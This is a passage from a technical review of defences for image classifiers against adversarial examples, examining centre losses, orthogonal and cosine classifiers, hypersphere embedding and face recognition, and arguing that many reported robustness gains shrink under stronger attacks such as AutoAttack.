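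Density describes only where clean images land, which weakens this argument. A network could place every training image exactly on its class centre and still send slightly altered images to another class's centre. Packing embeddings together doesn't add training images near the altered ones in pixel space, where the attacker makes changes.

Pang and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10, using 50-step PGD at 8/255:

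| Training | Clean | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% | at most 1% |
| Softmax over distances to the same fixed centres | 92.4% | 9.7% | at most 1% |
| Centre loss, centres in random directions | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Centre loss, centres spread as widely as possible | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial training with softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% |
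| Adversarial training with the centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% |

Without adversarial training, most of the apparent gain came from the squared-distance loss, and the wider spacing of the centres added about six points. The loss barely reduced clean accuracy and added little computation, so it would have been an easy way to gain partial robustness if the 24.8% had been real.

### What did the original attacks miss?

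Tramèr and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. They first noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This fits the geometry, since the squared distance between two centres is 222. Cross-entropy attacks work badly on such extreme logits, and dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the accuracy from 24% to 18%. The attack that succeeded ignored softmax and moved the embedding directly towards a wrong centre:

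minimise ‖z − μₖ‖², for each wrong class k in turn

Pang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues say they did not. Their paper describes attacks on their own loss, which they used for the results above. One of these had the same objective as Tramèr and colleagues' attack, apart from a factor of one half. The main difference seems to be how each group used it.

Their untargeted attack pushed the embedding away from its own centre, which can greatly increase the loss without changing the predicted label. For example, if an embedding starts on its centre and triples in length, it ends up 20 from that centre but 32.7 from every other one. The loss rises from 0 to 200, but the network still classifies the input correctly.

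Their targeted attack pulled the embedding towards the centre of a wrong class, but the table counts each targeted attack separately. An attacker who wants any mistake needs only one success across the nine wrong classes. If each attempt failed on 26.6% of images, independently of the others, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Real attempts are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but trying every class can still greatly increase the attacker's chance of success. The two tests may also have used different numbers of steps and restarts, although Pang and colleagues found that 100 or 200 steps did no better than 50.

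Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from many queries instead of computing it. With more queries per step, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% under PGD with the same number of steps. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. But SPSA had the same objective as PGD, so the agreement suggests that the gradient was accurate and is only weak evidence that following it was a useful direction for the attack.

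Another result in the original paper should have raised doubts about the centre-loss network's robustness. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack fooled it with a mean L2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for softmax and 0.68 for adversarial training with softmax. A change of 0.17 is a tenth of the largest L2 change that a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows, although some of the changes may have exceeded that limit at individual pixels.

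Croce and Hein tested a version with a reported accuracy of 31.4%, which matches the original paper's figure for a deeper network. Their cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, almost as high as on clean images. The targeted DLR attack, which targets each of the nine wrong classes, reduced it to 0.00%. The gradient-free Square Attack left it at 35.82%, so a tester who relied on that attack to check for gradient masking would have found the reported figure believable.

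A network trained with both the loss and adversarial training kept some robustness, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from the reported 55.0% to 43.48%. A defence from Mustafa and colleagues restricts the features inside the network as well as at the end, and its accuracy fell from 32.32% to 0.28% in the same tests.

### Orthogonal class vectors

In *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Xu, Li and Yang (2021) kept the squared-distance loss but changed the centres. They objected that the Max-Mahalanobis centres have non-zero values only in their first few entries, so with ten classes and 64 entries, the final layer ignores at least 54 entries. Their own class vectors are at right angles to each other and use every entry equally.

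The construction starts with a single number and repeatedly doubles the size of a matrix M:

M → [M, −M; M, M]

The semicolon separates the upper and lower halves. Starting from 1, two doublings give a 4 × 4 matrix whose first three columns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each pair of columns has an inner product of zero, so they can serve as the vectors for three classes. The actual classifier scales its vectors to length 10, which puts the centres 14.1 apart, slightly less than the optimal 14.9.

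Xu and colleagues supported their objection with a small MNIST experiment using a linear encoder. As they added dimensions to the embedding, accuracy improved with the orthogonal vectors and stayed flat with the Max-Mahalanobis ones. But a linear encoder can produce the same labels with either set, so the difference probably reflects how well the short training run worked.

On CIFAR-10, they trained one network on clean images only and another on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with these results at 8/255:

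| Attack | Orthogonal, clean images only | Orthogonal, with adversarial images | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62% | 80.43% | 79.42% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 78.68% | 48.83% | 48.44% |
| DeepFool | 32.22% | 51.31% | 48.70% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 44.15% | 42.99% |

PGD wrongly ranked the network trained on clean images as the most robust, by about 30 points. The likely cause is again the size of the logits. When the class vectors and embeddings both have length 10, the correct logit leads by about 100, which is enough to make cross-entropy gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which doesn't use cross-entropy, reduced that network's accuracy to 0.92% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

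Xu and colleagues nevertheless suggest the version trained on clean images as a temporary defence where accuracy or computing time matters most, because it resists "most typical attacks". It would protect only against attackers who chose a weak attack.

When trained on adversarial images, the orthogonal classifier beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.2 points under AutoAttack. This may be a real gain, but some small changes to the length of the classifier's vectors had a larger effect. Robust accuracy was 44.15% with length 10, 40.06% with length 12 and 43.68% with length 13.

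### A penalty on the angles between class vectors

A year earlier, Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, let the network learn its class vectors but penalised it for putting them too close together. They argue that robustness is equivalent to a wide angle between class vectors, since an attacker then has to turn the embedding further. They prove that the smallest angle among K vectors of length r is as large as possible when every pair has an inner product of −r²/(K − 1). For ten classes, this is the same spacing as in the Max-Mahalanobis loss. Their argument has the same gap as the angle bound, because it takes as given how far an attacker can turn the embedding.

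The training loss is

cross-entropy + 100 · ‖WWᵀ − Σ‖

where each row of W is a class vector, so WWᵀ contains all their inner products. Σ contains the desired values. The target length in the main experiments is 0.1, so Σ has 0.01 on its diagonal and, for ten classes, about −0.0011 everywhere else.

Xu and colleagues also changed the function that produces the embedding. Many networks end with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If every entry of a class vector is negative, its inner product with such an embedding can never be positive, so the network can hardly ever predict that class. ReLU also lets training lower the loss by lengthening the embeddings. They replaced it with Tanh, which keeps each entry between −1 and 1 and so limits the embedding's length.

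A large network trained this way on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.10% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 78.40% under 20-step PGD and 79.92% under DeepFool, both at 8/255, and 83.42% under Carlini and Wagner's attack with an L2 budget of 1. The PGD accuracy is higher than the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, which should raise suspicion, and Xu and colleagues didn't test AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients.

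This defence at least survived Carlini and Wagner's attack, unlike the orthogonal classifier. Large logits can't be why it survived, because the large network's embedding has 640 entries, which limits its length to 25.3, and a class vector of length 0.1 then gives a logit of at most about 2.5.

Tanh is a more likely explanation. Because the class vectors are so short, training has to push many embedding entries close to −1 or 1 to get moderate logits, and Tanh is nearly flat there. At an input of 5, its slope is about 0.0002. At 10, 32-bit arithmetic gives an output of exactly 1 and usually a slope of zero. These entries contribute almost nothing to the gradient, whatever loss the attacker chooses, so the attack mostly follows the few entries still on the steep part of the curve. An attacker could test this by using the values before Tanh.

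The researchers did try a version of the attack that had defeated the Max-Mahalanobis loss, on a small network with four convolutional layers. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | Attack on every class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 68.81% | 18.94% | 10.91% | 57.15% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 73.30% | 38.96% | 1.49% | 25.96% |
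| Weight penalty with Tanh | 81.43% | 56.22% | 59.11% | 64.88% |

The accuracies in the last column are too high for the attack to be a good test. The centre-loss network kept 25.96% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had used the same idea to reduce a larger network's accuracy to less than 0.5%. The attack was also far weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network.

The attack's objective may not suit a network trained with softmax. If the attack used the class vectors as centres, its objective was to bring a long embedding close to a vector of length 0.1. The easiest way to do that is to shrink the embedding, which need not change its direction or label. An attack that raises the inner product with each wrong class vector would be a better test.

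### Are distance-based classifiers less sensitive?

The newest argument for changing the final layer is Wang's claim that distances are less sensitive than inner products. If an attack disturbs the embedding by δ, the relative change in an inner product W·z is

‖δ‖ |cos γ| / (‖z‖ |cos θ|)

where γ is the angle between δ and W, and θ is the angle between z and W. The relative change in the distance from z to W is at most

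‖δ‖ / ‖z − W‖

In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Wang found that the angles between an embedding and the vectors of the wrong classes had a mean of 90.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 3.0. At such angles cos θ is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the first expression very large. The second expression stays moderate because the distance to those vectors is never close to zero.

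The calculation is correct, but it measures relative change, which does not decide the label. Suppose the vectors of classes A and B have length 1 and are perpendicular, and an embedding of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with A and 0.05 with B. An attack moves the embedding by 0.1 in the direction of B. The inner product with B rises from 0.05 to 0.15, an increase of 200%, while the distance to B falls from 1.38 to 1.31, a decrease of 5%. By this measure, the inner product is 40 times as sensitive as the distance.

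Yet both rules still choose A. If the attack keeps moving the embedding in the same direction, both switch to B when the total movement reaches 0.75. At that point, the inner products for A and B are both 0.8, and the distances are both 1.02.

Relative change also depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the labels and softmax probabilities unchanged, but the logit for B then goes from 10.05 to 10.15, a change of only 1%. A useful measure of robustness would compare the top class's lead with how fast an attack can reduce it.

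Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only single logits and leaves open how the final prediction is affected. The analysis also assumes that δ has the same length under both classifiers, which need not be true of separately trained networks. In one experiment, a ResNet-34 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with a distance-based layer kept much more accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-34 under AutoAttack's version of PGD. Neither the sensitivity ratio nor a test with one kind of attack shows whether the encoder improved or the attack became less effective.

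### Hybrid prototypes on adversarially trained networks

Wang also proposes a distance-based layer for networks that already have adversarial training. It leaves the encoder unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Keep a running average of the training embeddings for each class. These are the stable prototypes.
2. Run a batch of new images through the original classifier, and average the embeddings of the images it assigns to each class. These are the batch prototypes.
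3. Combine the two sets with a small learned linear layer.
4. Give each image the label of the nearest combined prototype.

The label of an image can therefore depend on the other images in its batch. The label can also jump, because a tiny change to an image may make the original classifier assign it to a different class, which moves the batch prototypes. Ordinary gradient attacks work poorly when labels jump like this. Wang found that an early version with only batch prototypes was not robust and had only masked the gradients.

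The evaluation therefore used two substitute models, the original classifier and one that replaced the abrupt class assignments in step 2 with smoothly changing softmax probabilities. Wang generated adversarial examples on both, tested them on the real system, and also ran Square Attack on it directly. The reported robust accuracy is the lowest from any of these attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the new layer raised the robust accuracy of four adversarially trained networks by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The strongest network's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255.

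The 76.4% would be the highest result on RobustBench, but it came from a less demanding test. To save computing time, Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100 and left out AutoAttack's FAB attack. Wang estimates that these changes raised the scores by about half a point. The original networks went through the same reduced test, which makes the comparison with them fairer.

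A bigger concern is that the original networks faced direct gradient attacks, while the hybrid system faced examples made on substitute models. Adversarial examples are usually less effective on a different model, so this difference alone could explain a gain of about two points. A more direct attack would compute the combined prototypes for a batch, hold them fixed for a few steps, and move the embedding towards each wrong prototype in turn.

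The ImageNet experiments with parts of the method removed also count against the sensitivity explanation:

| Final layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full hybrid method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without the stable prototypes | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned mixing layer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Distance rule without either | 76.5% | 55.1% |
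| Hybrid method with inner products | 73.1% | 55.3% |

The plain distance rule was 3.2 points worse than the original classifier, though it should have been better if lower sensitivity made distances more robust. Wang attributes this to the large number of classes, which a plain distance rule separates less well, and reports that a plain distance layer improved one CIFAR-100 network by 4.6 points. But that improvement was measured only against a cross-entropy attack, which depends on the scale of the logits, and changing the final layer can change that scale.

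## Does normalisation improve adversarial training?

Normalisation probably changes the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by only about one percentage point, and in several comparisons accuracy falls. Weaker attacks suggest gains of up to eight points, mainly because they work badly on the small logits of a normalised layer.

### How hypersphere embedding works

Pang and colleagues combined adversarial training with a cosine classifier in 2020. They called this hypersphere embedding, because embeddings and class vectors of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. Training uses the CosFace loss with a margin m, where y is the correct class:

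loss = −log [exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θₖ))], summed over all k ≠ y

Their CIFAR-10 networks used s = 15 and m = 0.2.

PGD and the optimiser both use cosine-based losses, but only the optimiser's loss includes the scale and margin. PGD uses the cosines directly, which is equivalent to a scale of 1.

Pang and colleagues added normalisation to ordinary adversarial training and to two variants that also use the clean images, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP). TRADES penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images, and ALP penalises differences between the logits for the two. Normalising adds very little training time. One fast training run took 11.48 minutes instead of 11.38.

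### Why might it help?

Pang and colleagues argue that normalising the embedding makes PGD more efficient, so training gets better adversarial examples from the same number of steps. The correct class's lead over a wrong class k is

(W_y − Wₖ)·z = ‖W_y − Wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the embedding and the difference of the two class vectors. An attack can reduce this lead by shortening z or by turning it, but only turning can change the label. Suppose the difference vector has length 1, z has length 10 and cos φ is 0.3, so the lead is 3. Halving the length of z cuts the lead to 1.5 and leaves the label alone. Turning z until cos φ is −0.05 makes the lead −0.5, and the label flips. If the length is fixed, the attack spends every step on turning.

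To test this, they attacked an ordinarily trained network and normalised the embedding only in the attack's objective. Accuracy fell from 67.09% to 62.89% under one-step PGD, and from 50.37% to 33.75% under two-step PGD. The network was the same each time, so the attack clearly got stronger. But normalising the embedding also shrinks the logits, which can by itself help PGD against a confident network. Dividing the logits by a constant would have separated the two effects.

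The derivation also assumes that one wrong class is much more probable than the other wrong classes, which gives the attack a clear direction. This may not hold with unscaled cosines, because they lie between −1 and 1, so no class can be more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as another. With ten classes, the other eight wrong classes can easily have a higher combined probability than the most probable wrong class.

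Normalisation should also make training concentrate on hard examples, because updates can no longer lengthen the embeddings of easy ones, and an easy image contributes less once its angle is small. Pang and colleagues measured the ratio of the loss gradient's size on attacked images to its size on the clean versions. After 70 passes through the training data, the ratio was higher with hypersphere embedding. This fits the argument, but ordinary adversarial training uses only attacked images, so the gradients on clean images did not contribute to the updates.

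The cosine gives less weight to images that the attack has pushed far past the boundary than to images close to it, because its slope is proportional to sin φ, which falls from 1 at 90 degrees to 0.5 at 150 degrees. Pang and colleagues tried to fix this problem by replacing cos θ with −θ, whose slope is constant. Under 500-step PGD, the change raised accuracy from 57.59% to 58.46% with ordinary adversarial training but lowered it from 60.75% to 60.43% with TRADES.

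Pang and colleagues argue that normalising the class vectors makes them more stable during training. In each update, a class vector moves towards the embeddings of its own images, and away from every embedding in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that class for that image. An untargeted attack usually makes the model classify a dog as a cat rather than a plane, so the dog vector keeps moving towards embeddings of attacked dogs that resemble those of cats. They say this makes class vectors oscillate in both length and direction. Normalisation fixes the vectors' lengths, so it stops only the oscillation in length.

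### The gain needs both normalisations

Pang and colleagues tested the parts separately, using ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| What the network normalises | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| Embeddings | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Class vectors | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| Both, with the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

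Normalising only the embeddings added half a point, normalising only the class vectors added nothing, and normalising both added five points. This is hard to reconcile with the arguments above, which imply that normalising the embeddings should by itself stop the attack from wasting steps and stop easy images from dominating training.

The scale of the logits explains the pattern better. If the network normalises only the feature vectors or only the weight vectors, the lengths of the others can still grow during training and make the logits large. If it normalises both, the logits used in the test attack are bare cosines, and their small scale spreads the attack's gradient over many wrong classes. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.6, the nearest wrong class 0.4 and the other eight −0.1. At a scale of 1, the nearest wrong class gets 17% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes,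 compared with more than 99% at a scale of 15.

Scale and margin also made a large difference. With TRADES and a scale of 15, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 increased clean accuracy from 82.53% to 84.88% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 60.35% to 62.02%. A margin of 0.5 lowered them to 74.71% and 56.27%. Training at a scale of 1 gave the best clean accuracy, 89.34%, but only 50.33% under PGD. These tests all used the same kind of attack, so they may not show which settings are the most robust.

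### How much of the gain survives other attacks?

Pang and colleagues tested each network with several attacks at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 without and with hypersphere embedding (HE). The feature attack works on the network's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + HE | TRADES | TRADES + HE | ALP | ALP + HE |
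|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 56.48% | 62.02% | 52.29% | 57.69% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 54.84% | 60.75% | 50.13% | 51.78% |
| DeepFool | 57.26% | 61.56% | 60.70% | 60.48% | 59.40% | 65.19% |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 55.09% | 58.13% | 49.55% | 48.64% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 53.58% | 53.50% | 50.54% | 51.86% |

Normalisation improves ordinary adversarial training by 6.0 points under 500-step PGD and by 0.5 points under the feature attack. With ALP, most of the gain disappears when PGD runs for 500 steps instead of 20.

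Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the network from ordinary adversarial training with hypersphere embedding. The attack used PGD with the training loss as its objective, including the scale of 15 and the margin. After 500 steps, accuracy was 52.54% instead of 57.59%. That is still 0.9 points above the 51.63% without normalisation, which they took as evidence that the improvement was not due to misleading gradients. But about 85% of the improvement had disappeared, which supports Xu and colleagues' suspicion that scale had inflated the original PGD results.

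A network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any one attack at the same budget, so the lowest figure for each network is the most informative. By that measure, including the adaptive attack, hypersphere embedding raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 51.23% to 52.54%. It barely changed the accuracy of TRADES, from 53.58% to 53.50%, and lowered that of ALP from 49.55% to 48.64%. The figures for the normalised TRADES and ALP networks don't include the adaptive attack, which might have lowered them further.

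The original Carlini–Wagner results are not much use for this comparison because the attack mostly failed. Accuracy was 84.00% without normalisation and 84.07% with it, barely below clean accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of objective inside 20-step PGD and measured accuracy of 54.79% without normalisation and 55.12% with it. This gain of 0.3 points is much smaller than the 3.4 points they found under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy.

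Pang and colleagues also tried three black-box attacks that estimate gradients from repeated queries. With ordinary adversarial training, normalisation raised accuracy by 1.2 points under ZOO, 0.3 under SPSA and 0.8 under NES. With ALP, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points under SPSA and 0.4 under NES. All three attacks used differences between logits, so the small scale would not have misdirected them. However, every network kept at least 63% accuracy, so the attacks were too weak to rank the networks reliably.

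The largest reported gain was on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 rose from 31.39% to 39.85%. If this attack also used bare cosines (a scale of 1), the thousand classes would have weakened it badly. For example, if the nearest wrong class had a cosine of 0.4 and the other 998 had cosines of 0, the nearest class would get only 0.15% of the weight. Pang and colleagues did not report a stronger attack on these networks.

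Ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, test robustness without relying on gradients. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, normalisation raised mean accuracy from 77.23% to 77.29% with ordinary adversarial training and from 75.36% to 75.78% with TRADES. With ALP, it rose by 2.8 points, but clean accuracy had risen by nearly as much. On corrupted ImageNet images, the gain was 1.8 points.

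### What is the gain over a matched baseline?

For their AutoAttack evaluation, Pang and colleagues trained networks with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training. With ordinary adversarial training and hypersphere embedding, robust accuracy was 53.16% for a WideResNet-34-10, the network used in the tests above, and 53.74% for the wider WideResNet-34-20. They gave no AutoAttack results for the same networks without normalisation.

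The same group soon provided a suitable baseline. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied the settings of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 while leaving the final layer alone. These are their results for a WideResNet-34-10:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
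| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Compared with the last row, hypersphere embedding gives a net gain of 0.97 points, or 97 of the 10,000 test images. For the WideResNet-34-20, the baseline is 53.26% and the gain is 0.48 points. Someone who used the baseline with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a common choice at the time, would have attributed a gain of 4.4 points to normalisation.

Both studies used a batch size of 128 and the same initial learning rate, but the baseline networks were trained for 110 passes through the data instead of 100, and their learning rate was lowered later in training. Differences like these could account for some of the remaining gain, or hide part of it.

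Simpler changes did about as well as normalisation. Label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than full confidence to the correct class, raised the WideResNet-34-10 baseline from 52.19% to 53.00%. TRADES with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ reached 53.83% on the same architecture, also without normalisation.

### What did other comparisons find?

Fakorede and colleagues found that adding hypersphere embedding to adversarial training slightly lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from 51.80% to 51.65% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.06% to 52.11% with TRADES. Their comparison may not be fully independent of the 2020 work, because their clean accuracy and 20-step PGD result for ordinary adversarial training with hypersphere embedding match the 2020 figures to two decimal places. They may have reused a network or copied some numbers.

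Two other studies tested cosine classifiers on unbalanced data, where normalising the class vectors should help more. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have many training images and others very few. They found that rare classes tend to have shorter class vectors, which puts those classes at a disadvantage. A cosine classifier removes this difference in length.

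In Wu and colleagues' comparison, replacing the linear layer with a plain cosine classifier lowered robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack, from 28.15% to 27.23%. They still favoured the cosine classifier, partly because it had the smallest gap between clean and robust accuracy, at 29.4 points compared with 34.2 for the linear layer. But the gap shrank only because clean accuracy fell from 62.33% to 56.59%, a larger drop than in robust accuracy. Adding a margin to the cosine classifier raised robust accuracy to 28.45%, slightly above the linear layer.

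Their full method, RoBal, combines a cosine classifier with several corrections for unequal class sizes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested its components. The most useful was the balanced softmax loss, which adds a bias to each class's logit based on the number of training images in that class. With a linear layer, this loss alone gave 29.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29.54% for the full RoBal method, and took 21 seconds per pass through the data, compared with RoBal's 39. Adding the cosine classifier to the balanced loss raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

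The table shows how accuracy changed in percentage points when each study added normalisation:

| Comparison | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | +5.66 | −0.15 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | +5.47 | −0.95 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training | +2.50 | −0.34 |
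| Fakorede and colleagues, CIFAR-100, TRADES | +2.89 | −0.55 |
| Wu and colleagues, plain cosine | +0.08 | −0.92 |
| Wu and colleagues, cosine with margin | +2.43 | +0.30 |
| Yue and colleagues, cosine added to balanced loss | +2.82 | −1.05 |

With normalisation, accuracy rose under PGD in all seven comparisons but fell under AutoAttack in six of them. Yue and colleagues suggest that normalisation weakens PGD by shrinking the gradient. But shrinking the gradient uniformly doesn't change PGD's steps, so poor step directions are a more likely cause.

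Normalisation may also add little because adversarial training already produces much of the same geometry. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that the class vectors and the average embeddings of each class become evenly spaced during adversarial training, for both clean and attacked training images. The class vectors then all have the same length, so dividing by it changes nothing. The effect was much weaker under TRADES-type training, which should therefore benefit more from normalisation. But in the table, normalisation hurt TRADES more than ordinary adversarial training, so this can be only part of the explanation.

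### Penalties on angles

Fakorede and colleagues thought that adversarial training wasn't making full use of the angles. Their own method, Angular-AT, removes the margin and adds two penalties to the cosine loss:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.55 · θ_y² + 0.48 · (average over classes of the highest cosine with another class vector)

Here θ_y is the angle in radians between the attacked image's embedding and the vector for its correct class. At 30 degrees θ_y² is 0.27, and at 90 degrees it is 2.47. The slope of this penalty grows with the angle, so the images whose embeddings the attack has turned furthest get the strongest correction. The other penalty pushes each class vector away from its nearest neighbour.

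The two penalties had quite different effects on CIFAR-10:

| Training loss | PGD, 500 steps | Carlini–Wagner objective | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss alone | 62.34% | 53.91% | 50.97% |
| With the penalty on θ_y | 61.52% | 56.85% | 53.10% |
| With the separation penalty | 63.37% | 55.06% | 51.15% |
| With both | 63.28% | 56.35% | 52.69% |

The penalty on θ_y gained 2.1 points under AutoAttack and lost 0.8 under PGD, so someone who tested only with PGD would have discarded the more useful penalty. Separating the class vectors did little under AutoAttack. Combining it with the penalty on θ_y may have done harm, although the 0.4-point difference is not large compared with the variation between training runs.

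The full method beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.9 points under AutoAttack but was still below plain TRADES, at 53.06%. On CIFAR-100 it beat both, scoring 25.32% against 23.89% for ordinary adversarial training and 24.65% for TRADES. Fakorede and colleagues chose the penalty weights that gave the best results in several experiments, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

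A more recent method deals with the oscillating class vectors directly. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, use one prototype per class as both its class vector and the centre of its embeddings. All the prototypes have the same length α, and the logit for class k is

logitₖ = prototypeₖ · z / α

This normalises the class vectors but not the embedding z. A penalty on the squared distance between z and its prototype limits the length of z. If z lies exactly on its prototype, the correct logit equals α, so α acts as the scale.

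Only clean images update the prototypes. Attacked images update the rest of the network, which has to bring their embeddings back to the prototypes. An attacked image of a dog that resembles a cat therefore can't pull the dog prototype towards the cats. Fixing the length of the class vectors would not prevent that pull. Another term pushes each prototype away from the nearest prototype of another class. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than leading adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They describe the robustness of their method as competitive in their abstract, but as better than that of those methods in their introduction. Wang's hybrid prototypes (2026) instead modify networks that have already been adversarially trained.

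### Do the most robust networks use it?

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked hypersphere embedding 62nd for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 53.74% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-20. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping ranked three places lower, with 53.42% on the same architecture. TRADES with the settings from *Bag of Tricks* ranked one place above hypersphere embedding, with 54.39%.

The leading network, a much larger WideResNet-94-16 trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The next network is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a step that removes small variations in the network's features. It ranks second because its accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

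RobustBench lists architectures and training data, but not whether a network normalises its final layer. The descriptions of the top ten mention synthetic images, changes to the architecture, combinations of several networks and a different training loss, but not cosine classifiers or hypersphere embedding. Most of the ten are WideResNets, which normally have a linear final layer, so these probably don't use normalisation. Extra data seems to matter far more than normalisation. A WideResNet-28-10, smaller than the network used for hypersphere embedding, reached 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images.

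## Are face recognition and image-text models, which compare by cosine, robust?

Comparing by cosine does not make face recognition networks or image-text models such as CLIP robust. Engineers usually train them without accounting for attacks. A change of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, fools CLIP on nearly every image, and even smaller changes fool face recognition networks on at least half of the pairs tested. Adversarial training helps a lot, and averaging over random noise can give a proven guarantee against very small changes.

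### Matching faces by angle

A face verification system takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It scales both embeddings to length 1 and accepts the pair if the squared distance between them is below a threshold. For vectors of length 1,

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a limit on the distance is also a limit on the angle. A threshold of 1.445, for example, accepts any pair with a cosine above 0.28, or an angle below 74 degrees.

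To dodge recognition, an attacker turns a photograph's embedding away from those of other photographs of the same person until the angle passes the threshold. To impersonate someone, the attacker turns it towards that person's embedding.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, trained the same 50-layer network with five losses. They then used a 20-step gradient attack, much like PGD, to search for the smallest change that fooled the network on each pair of photographs from a standard test set. The table gives the median change to a pixel value.

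| Training loss | Largest angle accepted as a match | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.0° | 1.66/255 | 1.41/255 |
| SphereFace | 68.8° | 1.50/255 | 1.25/255 |
| AM-Softmax | 62.7° | 1.41/255 | 0.92/255 |
| CosFace | 77.1° | 1.78/255 | 1.09/255 |
| ArcFace | 73.9° | 1.72/255 | 1.25/255 |

All five networks compare faces by cosine, including the one trained with softmax, so the table only shows whether a margin loss adds robustness, and the gain is very small at best. CosFace and ArcFace raised the change needed for dodging by 7% and 4%, while the other two margin losses lowered it. All four made impersonation easier, by 11% to 35%. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave the same pattern for L2 changes.

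Even the small gains against dodging may come from wider acceptance thresholds rather than better embeddings. The dodging results follow the accepted angles exactly, since an attack has to turn an embedding further to escape a wider threshold. A wider threshold should also make impersonation easier, which fits the results for CosFace and ArcFace but not for SphereFace and AM-Softmax, which accept narrower angles than softmax and were still easier to fool this way.

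AM-Softmax and CosFace both subtract a constant from the cosine, but the dodging results for the two networks differ by 0.37/255, three times the gap between CosFace and softmax. Training settings may therefore matter more than the choice of loss. Architecture also matters, since the median change for dodging ranged from 1.17/255 to 1.78/255 across eight architectures trained with the CosFace loss. Larger networks generally did better.

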